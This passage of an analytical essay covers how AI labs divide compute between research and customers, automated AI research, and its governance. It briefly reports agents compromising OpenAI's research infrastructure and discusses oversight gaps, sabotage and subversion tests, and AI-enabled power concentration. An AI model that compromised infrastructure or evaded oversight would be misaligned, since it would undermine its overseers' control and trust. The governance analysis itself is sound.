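| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
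| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than $3 billion | over 50% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai has the highest research share and the lowest revenue, $27 million in six months. A company with few customers has little other use for its compute, so a high research share can reflect either weak sales or a bet on automated research. Anthropic in 2026 is more informative because its sales were booming. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 businesses each bring in more than $100,000 a year. Anthropic therefore earns a lot from large customers, while OpenAI serves around a billion people. This difference in customers may be why OpenAI needs more of its compute to serve them.

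### Paying for the chips

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than it now earns. Its first filing listed commitments of about $800 billion, including $161 billion to lease Google's TPU chips through Broadcom and $115 billion to Google Cloud. A week later, an amended filing raised the total to $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of this is due before the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, while revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

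These commitments make it harder for Anthropic to neglect its customers. The company told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations. It also warned that customers could leave quickly, because they mostly pay for what they use and often have no long-term contract. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale would add more. It could get through a bad year or two, but it could not pay for everything it has ordered without much higher sales.

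Long contracts could also help research, though. Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in its seven largest infrastructure agreements. If demand fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips, so it could give the idle ones to researchers at no extra cost. Research might then get a larger share of compute because sales were disappointing, which is almost the opposite of what happens in AI 2027.

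### Competition for chips

Compute was scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Demand for coding tools and agents had grown so fast that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. In the third quarter, about half of Anthropic's compute bill, $5 billion, was for short-term capacity, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. It plans to replace this with cheaper capacity as its dedicated data centres open.

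A company that pays such prices could instead free some chips for customers at no extra cost by running fewer experiments. Anthropic paid the premium, which suggests that it thought both uses were worth more than the market price. It is unclear from the prices which use Anthropic would have cut back if the extra chips had not been available. But a company with enough money can avoid much of the choice by renting more chips, at least while other owners are willing to rent theirs out.

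One of those owners, SpaceX, is also a competitor, because it now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. It agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to its AI business in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*.

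SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is the clearest case so far of a leading AI developer choosing income over using its own chips. SpaceX's AI unit had an estimated 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Colossus 1 was about half of that. The company is also expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it has not given up on building its own models. Still, AI 2027 assumes that compute becomes most valuable inside the company that owns it, and SpaceX earned more by renting its chips to a rival. The forecast could still hold if the chips end up with whichever company is best at automating research. Anthropic must expect to gain at least as much from the chips, through research or sales, as it pays SpaceX in rent.

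Much less is known about how Google and Meta divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1 to 2.5 million. Google owned about 5 million in total and says that roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside companies' work and business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models. The other half supports DeepMind and systems that have little to do with frontier AI, such as content recommendation.

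Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier AI division, had about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.6 to 1.6 million. Meta also needs chips to choose the posts and ads people see. Outside analysts thought that frontier AI and these recommendation systems each had about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025, and Meta has given frontier AI a higher priority since then. None of these figures separates compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. Google and Meta can also fund AI research with money from their other businesses, so they depend less on selling access to their models than Anthropic and OpenAI do.

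### AI researchers in the accounts

No lab publishes a separate figure for the compute it uses to automate research. When an Anthropic engineer asks a team of AI agents to write and test code for a new training method, the company runs the same kind of model it sells to customers, but it may book the cost as R&D. The compute for synthetic data and for the agents' experiments probably goes under the same heading. A rise in R&D spending could therefore come from larger training runs, more experiments by people, or thousands of AI agents doing research, and the published totals would not show which.

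The 6% of compute that Dean forecasts for running AI researchers would be easy to miss in these totals. At Anthropic, 6% of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $590 million, while the whole compute bill rose by $4.3 billion from the previous quarter. At OpenAI, 6% of the $50 billion planned for 2026 would be $3 billion, more than the company spent on inference for all its customers in 2024. The jump in internal coding inference that OpenAI reported in July 2026 is the most direct evidence that this kind of use is growing, but it does not show whether research automation has reached 6% of all compute, or even 1%.

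## Stated plans and the governance of internal use

OpenAI has published target dates for automating its research. Sam Altman wrote in October 2025 that the company's internal goals were an automated AI research intern by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might "totally fail" (post reproduced at timkellogg.me, 2025). The post summarized a livestream from the previous day, in which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described the 2028 system as able to run research projects on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

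Altman gave a number of chips only for the intern. He did not say which chips he meant, or whether they would run the intern, its experiments or both. If he meant 200,000 to 500,000 H100s, that would be 11–29% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the fleet kept growing fourfold a year, it would have reached about 4.9 million by the end of September 2026, and the share would drop to 4–10%. If he meant newer chips worth 2.5 H100s each, roughly right for Nvidia's B200, the share of that larger fleet would be 10–25%. Most of these figures are above the 6% that Dean gives to running AI researchers, and all are below the 41% that includes experiments.

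On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company gave no number of chips this time, but it published figures on use. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than the humans did.

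These figures allow a rough estimate of the compute involved. If use follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, the average is about $3,800 per person a day, or $950,000 a year over 250 working days. If the research organisation has 2,000 people, which is a guess, the total is $1.9 billion a year, about 4% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The real cost of this use is probably lower, since customer prices include a profit margin, but the estimate leaves out the experiments that the agents run.

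The intern still needs a lot of help. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025. Much like Dean, the company expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

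OpenAI also reported restricting some of its own research on August 7, when it tightened security around Astra, its strongest class of model, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by about 2%. This was one week and one kind of research, but it suggests that when researchers cannot use chips for one project, those chips tend to go to another project rather than to customers.

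### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A company has more reason to give chips to research when research is producing good results. In November 2026, Pachocki published evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining had improved sharply. OpenAI measured the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

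Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI also wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

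Research done by AI is only one possible cause of the faster decline. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of compute already available. The data fit this explanation fairly well. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that pre-training had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most progress in that period came from post-training, which the measure leaves out.

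Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. A large improvement in loss may therefore produce a smaller improvement in what a model can do.

The loss figures measure the result of research, not the compute used to produce it. A bigger training run, a human researcher's idea and a thousand AI agents could all lower loss by the same amount, with very different effects on the compute budget.

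### Anthropic's code and Anthropic's progress

Dario Amodei wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were "now handing over almost all their coding to AI" (quoted in Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. That does not make research eight times as fast, because AI can write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and researchers also have to choose ideas, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

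Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. *My picture of the present in AI* gave a lower estimate of 1.6 times for engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Neither figure measures how fast the models improve.

METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from other labs. They tentatively credited AI with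 about 80% of the current acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Even so, METR's estimate is better evidence of faster research than counts of code, because it starts from what the models can do.

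Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year, so it matters whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above a doubling. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that level. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

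Anthropic's October filing with US regulators also discusses "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called this the "core business plan" and wrote that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The label, which is Mowshowitz's own reading, fits the large share of compute Anthropic spends on R&D, though the company still needs more revenue to pay for that research.

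Anthropic's leaders have also warned about this kind of research. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to Brinsa, Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In December, co-founder Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that keeps improving AI without people in control.

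### Why internal use worries governance researchers

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but the company's own staff may have used it for months by then. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants confirmed that researchers often start using new models before release, and one company employee had used internal tools to build about a thousand training environments. If progress speeds up, the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones could grow. At twice the earlier pace, a three-month delay creates as large a gap as a six-month delay did before.

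A model can also do damage without reaching a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

Chan and colleagues call the problem an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. AI agents work quickly and produce more code and experiments for people to check. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves may also lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them constantly, which people would not accept. AI could also do much of the checking. Whether the gap grows depends partly on whether companies use the time they save for oversight or for more research.

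Automation could also concentrate power. A company that depends on hundreds of researchers has to give some weight to their objections, because they can argue, resign or warn the public. If AI did most of the researchers' work, a handful of people could decide to develop a dangerous capability with few checks on them. Chan and colleagues cite work by Tom Davidson and others on how a small group could use AI to seize power. This danger depends on who directs the AI workforce, and it could arise even if that workforce used only a small share of the company's chips.

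The workshop participants disagreed about how far automation would go. Some expected AI to do more and more of the research until progress accelerated dramatically, while others expected the gains from automation to shrink and then level off. A third possibility was that tasks AI cannot do would hold up the rest. Research might also keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. A company would have good reason to move many more chips to automated research in the first case, but much less if people remained the bottleneck.

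Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the argument in advance. When AI fails at a task, optimists about automation expect better tools to fix the problem, while sceptics see a lasting limit. When AI succeeds, sceptics can say that companies have automated only the easy tasks. The participants also disagreed about whether AI that excels at AI research would be useful elsewhere without much new data and practice. They broadly agreed that an explosive acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it now.

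### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. Several concern oversight, and others would show how much of the research AI really does.

| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results |
| Tests of oversight systems | How often they catch an AI told to sabotage research |
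| Misalignment tests | How often AI behaves in unwanted ways |
| Compute efficiency | How fast the compute needed for a given result falls |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers think AI saves them time |
| AI use in major decisions | How far managers rely on AI, for example in launching training runs |
| Researchers' time | Whether people now mostly direct and check AI |
| Defects in AI-made work | How many errors get past review |
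| Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to undermine real research |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people |
| Distribution of compute | Whether internal use grows faster than customer use |
| Capital share of R&D spending | Whether spending shifts from people to compute |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval |

The capital share is among the easiest to calculate, because companies already record the costs for budgets and taxes:

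capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and other research costs has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute spending and keeps everything else the same, the share rises to 89%. The increase could come from AI replacing people, but also from a larger training run or higher chip prices.

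The distribution of compute would help to distinguish automation from general growth. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report separate figures for the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and customers, which is close to the breakdown in Dean's table. If internal inference grew much faster than customer inference, automation would be a more likely explanation than general growth. But a company's experiments would still appear as one total. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI with that used for experiments designed mainly by people, which would provide much of the missing detail.

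Companies have reason to keep these figures private, since publishing them would help competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report some of them to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals. Companies might also understate automation to avoid regulation, so outside auditors would need to check the numbers. Most of the measures also show automation only after it has happened.

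### Rules for internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it does not require companies to report how much of their research AI does. Toner and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice did much to make this visible. They also warned that the EU's AI Act may not apply to models that a company uses only outside the EU.

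Company policies add further requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" threshold for models that help its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could greatly speed up AI development. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The review before staff use addresses the period when outsiders cannot test the model, but OpenAI conducts it under rules it can change.

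OpenAI has called for a law that would make companies publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Pachocki has proposed that labs also agree on limits for pretraining loss and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that a limit on one kind of research could lead labs to move their chips to another kind that the limit does not cover.

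### Competition and early release

Competition may partly make up for the gaps in these rules, because a company that withholds its best model risks losing customers to a rival that sells a better model than it does. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's Astra. If customers switch that readily, withholding a much better model for a year would be expensive. This is a serious objection to the long release delays in AI 2027, although the company in that scenario protects its sales by releasing a cheaper model.

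The same competition pushes companies to automate their research. Toner and colleagues expect companies to do so as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike the effects on oversight. Pressure to release quickly can also leave less time for testing. Frequent releases have not closed the gap between public and internal models. In November 2026, days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published a chart of its loss figures that included a better model only OpenAI could use.
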